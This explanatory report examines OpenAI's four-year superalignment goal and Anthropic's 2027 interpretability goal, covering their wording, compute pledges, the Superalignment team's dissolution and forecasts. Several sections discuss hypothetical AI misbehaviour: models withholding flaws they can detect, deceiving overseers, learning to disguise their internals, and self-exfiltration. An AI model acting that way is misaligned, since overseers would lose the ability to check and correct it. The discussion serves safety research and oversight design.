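# Announced deadlines for solving AI alignment and interpretability: what OpenAI and Anthropic promised and how the goals fared

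## The announced goals and the terms needed to judge them

Two of the companies that build the most capable AI models have set dates for solving research problems in artificial intelligence, OpenAI for alignment and Anthropic for interpretability. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published *Introducing Superalignment*, in which Jan Leike, then its head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, set the company the goal to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". In April 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that his company had a goal of getting to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. As of early December 2026, OpenAI's date is seven months away. Anthropic's is a few weeks or a full year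 away, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of that year.

### What the two problems are

Alignment means making an AI system reliably act as its developers and users intend, including when nobody can check its work. Superintelligence means an AI system much more capable than the best humans across most intellectual tasks. In 2023, OpenAI used this word instead of the more common term AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level ability in all areas) because it wanted to aim at the harder target. Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations as well as its outputs.

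The alignment methods of 2023 relied on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI argued that these methods will not carry over to superintelligence because people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Supervision is already difficult even in ordinary code. In a podcast interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike told Filan (2023) that people are notoriously bad at finding bugs, so they can rate a faulty program highly. He proposed having a second model critique the first model's work, because a person who would have missed a bug can often confirm it once it is pointed out. This is an example of scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people judge AI work that is too difficult for them to judge alone. OpenAI planned to use such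 methods to align an automated alignment researcher, an AI system of roughly human skill that does alignment research, and then have it work on aligning superintelligence.

Interpretability matters most when a model's behaviour is misleading. Amodei compared testing for deception by talking to the model with asking a suspect whether he is a terrorist. The answer might be informative, but nobody would rely on it. Evidence from inside the model gives developers a second check. Amodei wanted them to be very hesitant to train on that evidence, because doing so might teach a model to look sound without being so. Leike similarly distinguished methods for training a model from methods for validating it, but he put less weight on interpretability. He called it neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment, because researchers might solve alignment from behaviour alone, and he had no good explanation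 of how complete interpretability would by itself align a superintelligence. On his view, a company could meet either goal and miss the other.

Both goals have dates because models keep improving whether or not safety research does. OpenAI thought in 2023 that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. Amodei thought in 2025 that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Leike worried most about an in-between case, in which a capable system is probably aligned but a few experts remain unsure, and the company gives up a lot of money each week it waits for them.

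OpenAI has not grown more confident since. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), the company wrote that it cannot assume progress in alignment and safety will keep pace with capabilities, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. On 30 November, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

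### How researchers look inside a model

A language model is a network of simulated neurons. As it processes a text, each neuron takes a numerical value, called its activation. Researchers can record every activation exactly and change any of them, but working out what they represent is hard. In image models, researchers found some neurons that represented a single recognisable thing, such as a car. In language models, most neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas, because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. It does this by spreading each concept over several neurons and using each neuron for several concepts, which researchers call superposition. If each concept were assigned its own pair of neurons instead of a single neuron, a thousand neurons could represent 499,500 concepts instead of 1,000.

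The unit of study therefore became the feature, a combination of neurons that corresponds to a concept. The simplest way to find one is a linear probe. In a toy case from the blog Astral Codex Ten, a model has three neurons whose activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) on texts about cats. These averages define a direction, and later activations that point the same way are a good sign that the model is representing cats. A probe finds only what a researcher thought to look for, but a sparse autoencoder can find features without a researcher choosing the concepts in advance. It is a second network trained to rebuild each list of activations x as a weighted sum, x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, from a long dictionary of directions d, while a penalty keeps nearly all the weights f at zero. Because only a few directions can be active at once, each tends to correspond to one concept. Anthropic used this method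 to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thought that even a small model might hold a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be at most about 3 per cent of the total.

Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. When Anthropic turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. A circuit is a group of features that act on one another in steps. For example, if a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature triggers "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" triggers "Austin".

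Enthusiasm for feature maps has since cooled. According to Astral Codex Ten, by 2024 and 2025 teams that mapped the same model were reporting different results, and a feature that researchers had labelled "God" might activate on any vaguely religious text, or on text unrelated to religion. Attempts to use the maps in practice, for instance as lie detectors, generally did no better than simpler methods. A feature's label is therefore a hypothesis that needs testing, which matters for any goal of reliable detection.

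### Goals, commitments, forecasts and capability targets

Press reports often blur different kinds of statement about the future, such as goals and predictions. When OpenAI announced its four-year goal, Tech Newsday's *OpenAI announces Superalignment initiative to ensure safe AI* reported that the team believed the main obstacles could be solved in four years. OpenAI had written that it was optimistic about a concerted effort but "not guaranteed to succeed". In 2025 The Information, a technology news outlet, described OpenAI's dates for automating its own research as a "very specific prediction". Altman had called them a goal and added, "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

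A goal is an outcome that a company is working towards. It is not a promise or a prediction, so a company can sensibly announce a goal that it thinks it has only a 50% chance of meeting, if the attempt is worth making. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current edition of its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, requires the company to keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals that first appeared in February 2026. In the policy, Anthropic describes the entries as "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

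Such goals are supposed to put pressure on a company because missing them would be embarrassing. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by one of the people who developed the idea of these policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, explains that this pressure does not depend on ironclad commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes Anthropic's own admission that missed goals would "reflect poorly" on it. For this to work, the goals must be worded precisely enough for outsiders to notice a miss.

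A binding commitment is a promise about the company's own conduct, which the company can keep by deciding to. Anthropic makes one in its policy when it writes, "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." A Risk Report is its assessment of the dangers of its models. A company can't guarantee a scientific discovery, which is a good reason not to commit to solving alignment by a given date. OpenAI's 2023 announcement included both a research goal and a pledge within its control, of 20% of its secured compute, meaning the computing power it already had or had ordered at that date.

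How firmly a commitment binds a company depends on who can release the company from it. In the May 2025 edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic described a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The policy was rewritten in February 2026 and now promises to delay development only in set scenarios, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor, though the company would "strongly consider" a pause in others. Although Anthropic had made the promise to the public, its own board could approve the change. Commitments made under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since 1 January 2026, are harder to abandon. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, as Anthropic explained when it endorsed the bill, pay penalties if they break the commitments in it. Anthropic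 therefore has a separate compliance framework for the law and keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and it can turn out false. Amodei makes one in his essay, a few paragraphs before the 2027 goal. He would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. Counting from April 2025, that means by 2030 to 2035. This forecast probably sets a higher bar than the goal does, but the dates are far enough apart that nobody should read 2027 as his best guess of when the problem will be solved.

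A capability target is a goal to make AI more powerful. On a livestream on 28 October 2025 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*), Altman set two such targets, an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Reaching a capability target does not make anyone safer, and it may shorten the time left for safety research. These targets do overlap with OpenAI's alignment plan, since, as the company wrote in September 2026, an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. But a capability target is met if the system can do the research, while the alignment plan also requires that people have good grounds to rely on the results.

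### Questions to ask of a dated goal

Seven questions bring out how much a dated goal amounts to:

1. What is the company to deliver?
2. By when?
3. What evidence would show that it has succeeded?
4. Who judges that evidence?
5. What people and computing power does the work get?
6. Under what conditions does the date hold?
7. What must the company do if it fails?

Words of degree such as "core" and "most" leave a goal unclear until someone defines them. A comparison is easier to judge because anyone with both sets of results can check it. For example, one of Anthropic's roadmap goals was a red-teaming method (a way for testers to attack their own system) that would outdo all the participants in its bug bounty programme, who look for flaws from outside.

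Much of the evidence for judging a goal about detecting faults comes from model organisms, models that researchers deliberately train to have a known fault. Before Amodei's essay, Anthropic ran an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others searched for it. More than one team found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Judging a test also requires its false-alarm rate, the share of sound models or behaviours it wrongly flags, because a test that flags every model catches every fault but is useless. Results on models in actual use come mainly from alignment audits, structured searches for hidden faults in a model's goals or behaviour, usually done before release. Developers report them in system cards, the documents they publish with each model on its abilities, tests and risks.

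Whether a goal counts as met can depend on who judges it. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its research-intern target "according to our measurements". By "intern" it meant a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, which that definition allows. OpenAI had set a stricter test for its alignment goal, requiring evidence that convinces the machine learning and safety community. Leike told Filan that his team was badly placed to audit OpenAI's models because it was not independent of OpenAI.

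Many deadlines slip because conditions are not met or resources are short, and a company is easier to judge afterwards if it names both in advance. Leike's timetable depended on AI systems becoming capable enough to do useful alignment research. If they did not, he said, the project might take longer, "but for the best reasons", since the danger would be further off too. In 2026 Anthropic moved one security deadline from May to September because it had put the resources into another goal.

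Leike accepted that OpenAI would have to tell the public if it missed its goal, but Amodei attached no such duty to the 2027 goal. Anthropic accepted such a duty for its later roadmap, since each Risk Report must cover any goals the company failed to meet.

### The dated goals

| Company | Announced | Wording | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 July 2023 | "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" | July 2027 |
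| Anthropic | April 2025 | "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" | 2027 |
| OpenAI | 28 October 2025 | Capability target: an automated AI research intern | September 2026 |
| OpenAI | 28 October 2025 | Capability target: an automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Anthropic | 24 February 2026 | Red-teaming that surpasses the combined bug bounty participants | 1 January 2027 |
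| Anthropic | 24 February 2026 | "comprehensive, centralized records" of critical AI development work, with AI to analyse them | 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic | By May 2026 | Phase 1 of "moonshot R&D" security projects | 30 September 2026 (at first 15 May) |
| Anthropic | By May 2026 | "a strong majority" of a list of key security improvements | 1 July 2027 |
| Anthropic | 2026 | Attack investigations with "minimal or no human involvement" | 1 January 2027 |
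| Anthropic | 19 October 2026 | Policy proposal on embedded third-party evaluators | 15 December 2026 |
| Anthropic | 19 October 2026 | Policy framework on the pace of AI development, or an explanation for not publishing one | 15 January 2027 |

The 2026 entries for Anthropic come from its announcement of 24 February, which gave examples of its first goals (Anthropic, 2026), and from the roadmap itself, last revised on 19 October (Anthropic, 2026). Most of the entries concern security, misuse or policy. The roadmap's only goal under the heading of alignment was a set of measures to ensure that Claude follows its constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave. Anthropic retired that goal in its existing form in the October revision and has not yet set a dated replacement.

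## What OpenAI's four-year goal committed it to

OpenAI's announcement of 5 July 2023 gave an exact deadline but left out most of what an outsider would need to judge whether the company had succeeded. Jan Leike filled many of the gaps that summer in two long interviews, one with Filan and one with Rob Wiblin, then head of research at the careers charity 80,000 Hours. His answers were not company policy, but they are the best evidence of what the wording meant, because he and Ilya Sutskever wrote the announcement and led the new team.

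### What the company had to deliver

"Core technical challenges" could mean aligning an AI researcher of roughly human skill or something far more capable than any person. When Filan asked, Leike said that the human-level researcher was only a means to an end. By mid-2027 he wanted the general technical methods for aligning a superintelligence with a set of human values. He pictured a system that might also think much faster than people and work as many cooperating copies. Having only a trustworthy AI research assistant in July 2027 would therefore not meet OpenAI's goal.

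The goal was narrow in other respects. Leike described the task as aligning one AI system to one set of human values. Choosing the values, preventing people from misusing AI, and stopping a rival from building an unaligned system were separate jobs. He told Wiblin that companies might align very capable systems to shareholder returns, and that people could end up worse off even if every system did what its owner intended. Other teams also kept responsibility for ChatGPT's everyday faults, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its own rules. Leike thought that getting very good at fixing jailbreaks would not necessarily help much with superintelligence. OpenAI did say that it planned to share its results broadly and considered work on the safety of other companies' models an important part of the effort.

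Leike was more modest with Wiblin about what people could achieve by themselves. He did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than humans, and he thought perhaps nobody alive could work it out. But people might not have to if they could align the next generation of models well enough to trust its help with the generation after that, and then repeat the process. Under this plan the goal stays the same, but AI systems do much of the work, and people have to judge whether the result is right.

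### What would count as proof

The requirement to convince the machine learning and safety community appears in a footnote to OpenAI's announcement. If the company could not reach very high confidence, it hoped its findings would at least help others plan.

Leike seems to have meant this seriously. He told Wiblin that people easily convince themselves they have done well at something they care about, so the team would have to persuade outside experts and auditors, who could look at its data and code. He also expected the standard to be higher for more capable systems. For a superintelligence, he wanted more confidence than a set of experiments could give. He hoped for formal verification (a mathematical proof that a system has some property) or a learning method with theoretical guarantees, but he did not know whether either was possible.

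But neither Leike nor OpenAI specified who belongs to the community or how much of it has to agree. Leike told Filan that experts disagreed a lot about which research directions were promising, so they would probably not agree quickly on a solution. If nearly everyone has to agree, OpenAI could solve the problem and still miss the deadline, while a loose reading would let it claim success by citing a few sympathetic experts.

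One of Wiblin's listeners suggested that OpenAI make a firmer commitment not to deploy systems above some level of capability until there was a broad scientific consensus that alignment had been solved for them. Leike did not take up the suggestion and replied that OpenAI would have to convince scientists anyway, because he did not think the world would let it build something catastrophically dangerous. He was predicting what governments and the public would allow, which did not commit OpenAI to any limit.

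### How the plan was supposed to work

To align its first automated researcher, OpenAI planned to develop a training method that works on tasks people struggle to evaluate, validate the trained model, and stress test the whole process. It would then hand over research to the model.

For the training step, OpenAI relied on scalable oversight, and Leike wanted to try all the proposed versions and measure which worked best. In one version, debate, two models argue about a question in front of a human judge. In another, recursive reward modelling, people train an assistant on the relatively easy task of helping them evaluate work, then use it to supervise a harder task.

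To test a method like this when nobody knows the right answer, Leike proposed planting flaws. Researchers take a piece of work and make a copy with a subtle error in it. They show people one of the two versions at random, with or without AI help, and count how often people find the error. The original need not be perfect, because researchers know that the altered copy is worse. Leike told Wiblin that in an earlier OpenAI experiment, people found 50% more flaws in summaries if they saw critiques written by a GPT-3.5 model.

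Planted flaws can also expose a model that fails to report problems it could detect. Researchers train one copy of the model to tell flawed work from sound work and ask another copy to describe what is wrong. If the detector catches 90 of 100 planted flaws but the critic mentions only 60, the model can detect at least 30 flaws that it isn't reporting. Leike called this difference the discriminator-critique gap. He told Filan that a small gap would be somewhat reassuring, because a model that could plant a hidden fault in code should also be able to recognise one.

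Even with help, people will check only a small part of what an AI system does, so the team also studied generalisation, how a model applies its training to cases nobody supervised. A model that people have corrected for writing buggy code might learn not to write bugs, or it might learn only to avoid bugs that people notice. Its behaviour would look the same either way whenever somebody was checking. To study this on a small scale, the team labelled questions easy if a small model got them right and hard if it didn't. They then trained a large model on only the easy questions and measured how well it did on the hard ones.

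In the validation step, OpenAI would search automatically for bad behaviour and worrying signs inside the model. Leike wanted the methods to check one another. The team could train one model with scalable oversight and test it with generalisation and interpretability methods, then train another with generalisation and test it with scalable oversight. Interpretability was the least mature of these. OpenAI had used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, and to score the explanations by how well they predicted each neuron's activity on new text. Most explanations were poor. Leike told Filan he would be impressed when researchers could learn something new about a reward model, the network that scores answers during training, in a system the size of GPT-4.

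For the stress test, researchers would train models to deceive them and see whether their methods detected it. The hidden goals would be harmless, such as running a Python command that does nothing or getting someone to say a catchphrase. The team wanted to learn how hard it is to produce a model that deceives consistently, and how many hints researchers have to give it before it passes every check, rather than to repair these models. If a model needs many hints to pass, developers have more reason to trust one that passes without any.

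Once a model had passed, OpenAI would run it on a very large scale. Leike expected AI to take over one kind of task after another until it did 99% or 99.9% of the work. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks and these then take up almost no human time, the output of the human researchers grows by a factor of 1/(1 − f). That is 100 times at 99% and 1,000 times at 99.9%, so much of the benefit comes from automating the last few tasks, which may well be the hardest. Leike expected the whole industry to automate running experiments, but alignment researchers would have to automate choosing which alignment questions to pursue. The model's first job would be to align its successor, while people reviewed and published the results. OpenAI pledged 20% of its secured compute because the plan was to turn computing power into alignment research.

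### The timetable and its conditions

OpenAI announced no intermediate milestones. When Filan asked where the team should be after two years, Leike worked backwards from the end date and gave the following timetable.

| By | What the team should have |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | A set of techniques that it would trust to align the automated researcher, with mostly engineering left to do |
| Mid-2026 | The automated alignment researcher mostly finished, if AI models are capable enough |
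| Mid-2027 | The core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence solved |

The last row gives the team about one year to get from a human-level automated researcher to a superintelligence, the part of the problem Leike understood least. One year is plausible only if the automated researchers work extremely fast. Leike imagined them doing the equivalent of thousands of years of work every week if AI progress suddenly accelerated.

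One of Wiblin's listeners asked Leike whether four years was when he expected human-level AI, and Leike answered that the date was a middle ground. Nobody knew how much time there was, and he wanted a goal that was ambitious but achievable, and early enough for the results to be useful if AI improved very quickly. He was not estimating how long the research would take, so the date is better evidence of how urgent OpenAI thought the problem was than of how hard it was.

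Leike attached conditions that were not in OpenAI's announcement. One was that AI models would become good enough to do alignment research. The team had already tried GPT-4, including fine-tuning it on alignment data, and found it not very useful. If progress was fast, superintelligence might arrive in less than four years and the team would have to change its plan. Only slow progress would excuse a late result, and OpenAI can hardly say progress has been slow now that it claims to have an automated research intern.

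Leike told Filan that if the models were ready but the alignment methods were not, OpenAI might, after telling the public, look for a way to get more time or change its approach. He told Wiblin he thought the leading AI companies would have to act together, put more resources into alignment and slow down their work on capabilities. He also thought his team should publish its evidence so that others could reach the same conclusion. He could not promise any of this, since OpenAI's board had the last say on whether to release a model.

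If it missed the goal, OpenAI was therefore committed only to admitting it, and that commitment came from an interview with Leike, not from the company's announcement. Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. The company has since conceded, before the deadline, that the work is unfinished. Its *AI progress and recommendations* states that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, and that this "requires more technical work".

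### The odds, then and now

Leike told Filan he put the chance that some version of the plan would succeed in aligning superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier. That estimate had no deadline. Filan had mentioned a play-money prediction market at 15% for success within four years, which Leike pointed out could be much harder. Leike did not give a figure of his own for the four-year goal. His estimate is sometimes quoted as about 80% and compared with 22% on Manifold, a prediction site where people bet with play money, but his figure in the transcript is 85%, and the two estimates are for different questions.

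Much of his optimism came from experience with language models. They learn a great deal about human values from text before anyone tries to align them, and training them on human feedback had worked better than he expected. People preferred a model the size of GPT-2 trained this way to GPT-3 without this training, although GPT-3 was about 100 times larger. He also thought that researchers could now measure progress, and that checking research is generally easier than doing it.

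Leike argued that he would have become more pessimistic if human feedback, the first serious method, had failed, so its success should make him more optimistic. He did not claim that it would work on a superintelligence. His argument is sound, but it does not show how much more optimistic he should be. Human feedback relies on human judgement, so it should work well on models that people can still judge, whether or not alignment becomes very hard later. Its success is therefore only weak evidence about how hard alignment will become. Wiblin made a similar point, saying that models had become better at knowing what people want, which doesn't mean that they care about it. Leike agreed that getting them to care was the main problem.

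Forecasters on the site Metaculus now think that OpenAI has almost no chance of meeting the goal. On the day of the announcement, a user opened the question *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* (NMorrison, 2023). The combined forecast was 1% in September 2025, from 215 people, and still 1% in June 2026, from 218. The question resolves as "yes" if OpenAI announces success by 30 June 2027, even if the announcement convinces nobody, so the forecasters doubt that the company will even claim to have succeeded.

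OpenAI had not named a judge for its goal, so the creators of two Manifold prediction markets, both now closed, had to choose their own. *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* relied on Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who is known for his pessimism. Its creator settled it as "no" on 20 May 2024, taking a retweet by Yudkowsky as confirmation. The creator of *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* relied on their own judgement and settled it as "no" on 17 May. They wanted a result as important for alignment as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was for deep learning. One example was finding the circuit that does addition in GPT-3 and editing it to introduce a chosen error. Both markets had a clause for the case that OpenAI dissolved the team, which it did that month, so their outcomes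 are evidence about OpenAI's persistence but only weak evidence about how hard the research was.

A third market is relevant to Leike's promise to tell the public. In July 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align* gave OpenAI a 23% chance of admitting this after 2027, even though saying that it hadn't solved the problem yet but was optimistic would be enough. Only 24 people had traded, so the price is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the fact that OpenAI as a company never promised to report on the goal.

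### Whether an AI alignment researcher would already be dangerous

In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the resources and the stated willingness to change course, but was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan and could not see how it made the hard parts of the problem easier. Liron Shapira, the founder of a relationship-coaching company, argued in The Information that OpenAI should pause instead.

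The main objection, which Filan put to Leike in detail, is that a system good enough to do alignment research is already dangerous. Such a system has to be smart and creative, plan towards a goal, and be very good at thinking about how AI systems go wrong. The same abilities would make a misaligned system hard to catch. OpenAI would then need to solve much of the alignment problem before it could safely use the system meant to solve it.

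Leike answered that research can be broken into small tasks. A model that suggests the next experiment, or writes the code for it, does not have to pursue long-term goals, and people can judge each piece of work separately. OpenAI can accept a less capable system if that is the result, because an automated alignment researcher does not have to compete in a market. Filan objected that choosing the next experiment requires the big picture. Leike replied that researchers could put the larger aim in the model's instructions while still training it only on whether each suggestion looked good to a person. This answer is reasonable for an assistant but less convincing for a system that does 99.9% of the work, because somebody or something has to combine the pieces. Leike also said it was "very unclear" whether step-by-step training would keep up with training on final results.

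Leike also relied on research being easier to check than to do. Filan worried that because people train the AI critic too, it might learn to write criticisms that merely sound right, and that each round of training with its help would then make the reviewers more confident in their mistakes. Leike called this a valid concern and one of the key things to find out, and he proposed training deceptive models to see whether the oversight caught them. In a forum discussion of OpenAI's announcement, one commenter said the crux was whether a smart system could get something malicious past a motivated supervisor who has an equally smart AI helper. Testing the oversight with planted flaws can show this only for the kinds of flaw that are planted. Leike's partial remedy was to have AI systems plant the flaws, because theirs would be closer to the ones AI systems produce.

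In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Mowshowitz warned that testing a model's internals can teach it to disguise them. In his interview with Wiblin, Leike was as wary as Amodei of training on such evidence, but he didn't explain what developers should do instead when it reveals deception. Discarding models that fail and training new ones until one passes still selects for models that pass, though more weakly. Wiblin also pointed out that if the first automated researcher was misaligned and nobody noticed, it could lead all the later work astray. Leike replied that people would review each result using monitoring tools, and that he worried more about finding out how aligned a system really is than about improving its alignment.

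Leike thought that the danger came from particular skills, such as lying consistently or self-exfiltration (copying itself out of the company's control). Researchers can measure these skills and compare them with how much the model helps with alignment. He considered it an empirical question whether models would become useful for alignment research before they became dangerous. Wiblin suggested that breaking out and inventing a biological weapon might be easier than aligning AI. Leike was "pretty optimistic" that useful research would come first, but he admitted to a lot of uncertainty. He said security measures would help for a while, but after that developers would have to show that the model would not try to escape. That is the alignment problem again. Leike did not name a level of dangerous skill at which OpenAI would stop using a model for research.

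## Whether OpenAI supplied the people and computing power

Of everything in its July 2023 announcement, OpenAI had the most control over how many people and chips it would devote to aligning superintelligence. It pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years, but set no figure for staff.

### What the 20% covered

Leike confirmed to Wiblin two weeks later that "secured" included chips already on order but not anything ordered after the pledge. The distinction was easy to miss, and Wiblin himself introduced the project to his audience as receiving over 20% of OpenAI's computing power.

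A sceptical listener had noticed that a fixed amount would become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company bought more chips. Leike did not dispute this, but he thought people should compare the pledge with OpenAI's earlier spending on alignment, not with its spending on capabilities. By that measure, he said, the increase was "not just like a 3x, but a lot more than that".

How much the share shrinks also depends on how OpenAI meant to spread the 20% over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, quoted a source who said the team never found out. The pledge could have meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

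An example with invented round numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips installed or on order in July 2023, and its total then triples every year. Twenty percent of the July 2023 total is 20,000 chips. The table gives the number of chips used for alignment each year and, in brackets, their share of the company's total.

| Year from July | All chips | 20% every year | 5% a year | 1% for three years, then 17% |
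|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100,000 | 20,000 (20%) | 5,000 (5%) | 1,000 (1%) |
| 2024 | 300,000 | 20,000 (6.7%) | 5,000 (1.7%) | 1,000 (0.3%) |
| 2025 | 900,000 | 20,000 (2.2%) | 5,000 (0.6%) | 1,000 (0.1%) |
| 2026 | 2,700,000 | 20,000 (0.7%) | 5,000 (0.2%) | 17,000 (0.6%) |
| Chip-years over four years | 4,000,000 | 80,000 (2%) | 20,000 (0.5%) | 20,000 (0.5%) |

Even if the company keeps 20,000 chips on the problem throughout, alignment gets only 2% of its computing over the four years. If the 20% is a fixed amount to be used up by 2027, alignment gets 0.5%. If the company's computing only doubles each year, the figures are about 5% and 1.3%. A pledge like this can be a large increase for alignment research and still be weak evidence of how the company ranks safety against making its models more capable.

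Using most of the computing power near the end would have suited Leike's plan quite well. He told Wiblin that none of the existing methods was ready to run at scale, and that the need for computing power would be greatest once there was an automated alignment researcher. But it would also mean that nobody outside OpenAI could call the pledge broken before July 2027.

Leike said the computing power was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". For example, his team might develop a method, and another team that was good at scaling up methods might then use much of the allocation on it. OpenAI had likewise written that it expected many teams to contribute. But the purpose was narrower than safety in general, so computing power used for the everyday safety of ChatGPT or for preventing misuse, work that stayed with other teams, should not count towards the 20%.

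### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its share came from the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for projects that came up between budget meetings, but the sources said that OpenAI's leadership routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. The team still published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

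In the summer of 2023, Leike had been "pretty confident" that if his team used up its 20% and had a good plan for using more computing power, it could make a strong case for getting a lot more.

All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, so readers cannot check what they were in a position to know or whether they had a grievance. They had a reason to hide their names, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the vested equity of former staff who criticised it. Altman said the company had never done so and was changing the terms. Leike made a milder claim under his own name, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", which supports the claim of a shortage but does not show how large it was.

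The sources also disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Ilya Sutskever's vote, fired Sam Altman and then reinstated him after a staff revolt. One said the team had been short of resources from the start. If so, the feud between Altman and Sutskever cannot have caused the shortage, and OpenAI was underfunding the work even while Sutskever, its chief scientist, was leading it.

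Kahn's report is good evidence that the team was short of computing power, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its pledge, since the company could in principle have been using it elsewhere or saving it for later. No public breakdown has turned up that would show whether it did either.

### How the team ended

Kahn's sources said Sutskever never returned to work after the November crisis, and they denied reports that he was still leading the team remotely. The team therefore had one active leader instead of two for about half its existence, and it had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute.

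OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024. Leike posted "I resigned" on 15 May, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, and explained why two days later in posts on X. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) also reports his complaint that OpenAI put too little computing power into learning to steer and control systems much smarter than people. Sutskever's exit prompted Leike to resign after he had struggled to get resources, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*, which drew on a Bloomberg report.

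By then, ten months after announcing the team, OpenAI had dissolved it as a separate unit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024) reports that the company told Bloomberg it was integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts. OpenAI told Axios that the change had begun "weeks ago". Kahn describes a more abrupt change, in which OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, after Leike had resigned that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Both accounts may be true if managers had started to move the work before telling everyone doing it.

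OpenAI named co-founder John Schulman as the new scientific lead for alignment. Altman conceded that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do", and in a longer reply he and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would test models under development much more and do less theoretical work on making future models safe. That would be a change of direction, because Leike had told Wiblin that his team's job was to solve "alignment problems that we don't really have yet".

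More people left over the summer. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), published in August, reported Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI were gone. Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, was a critic of the company who had resigned because he no longer trusted its leaders to handle AGI responsibly, and he was counting a wider group than the Superalignment team. The article also listed Schulman among the departures. When he left, OpenAI had lost all three of the people it had chosen to lead the work within about three months.

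### What happened to the other safety teams

OpenAI had a second group, AGI Readiness, working on long-term questions. It studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, and worried particularly about a few companies controlling most of the world's AI capability. OpenAI disbanded it in 2024 as well.

Much of what the public knows about this group comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI, which he co-founded, of betraying its charitable mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Rosie Campbell, a former member of the group, testified in the spring of 2026. In testimony quoted by NeuronFeed, she said that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined and that people there commonly talked about AGI and safety, but that "over time it became more like a product-focused organization". She also said that Microsoft released GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment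 Safety Board had evaluated the model. Campbell testified under oath and had worked at OpenAI, but Musk's side called her as a witness.

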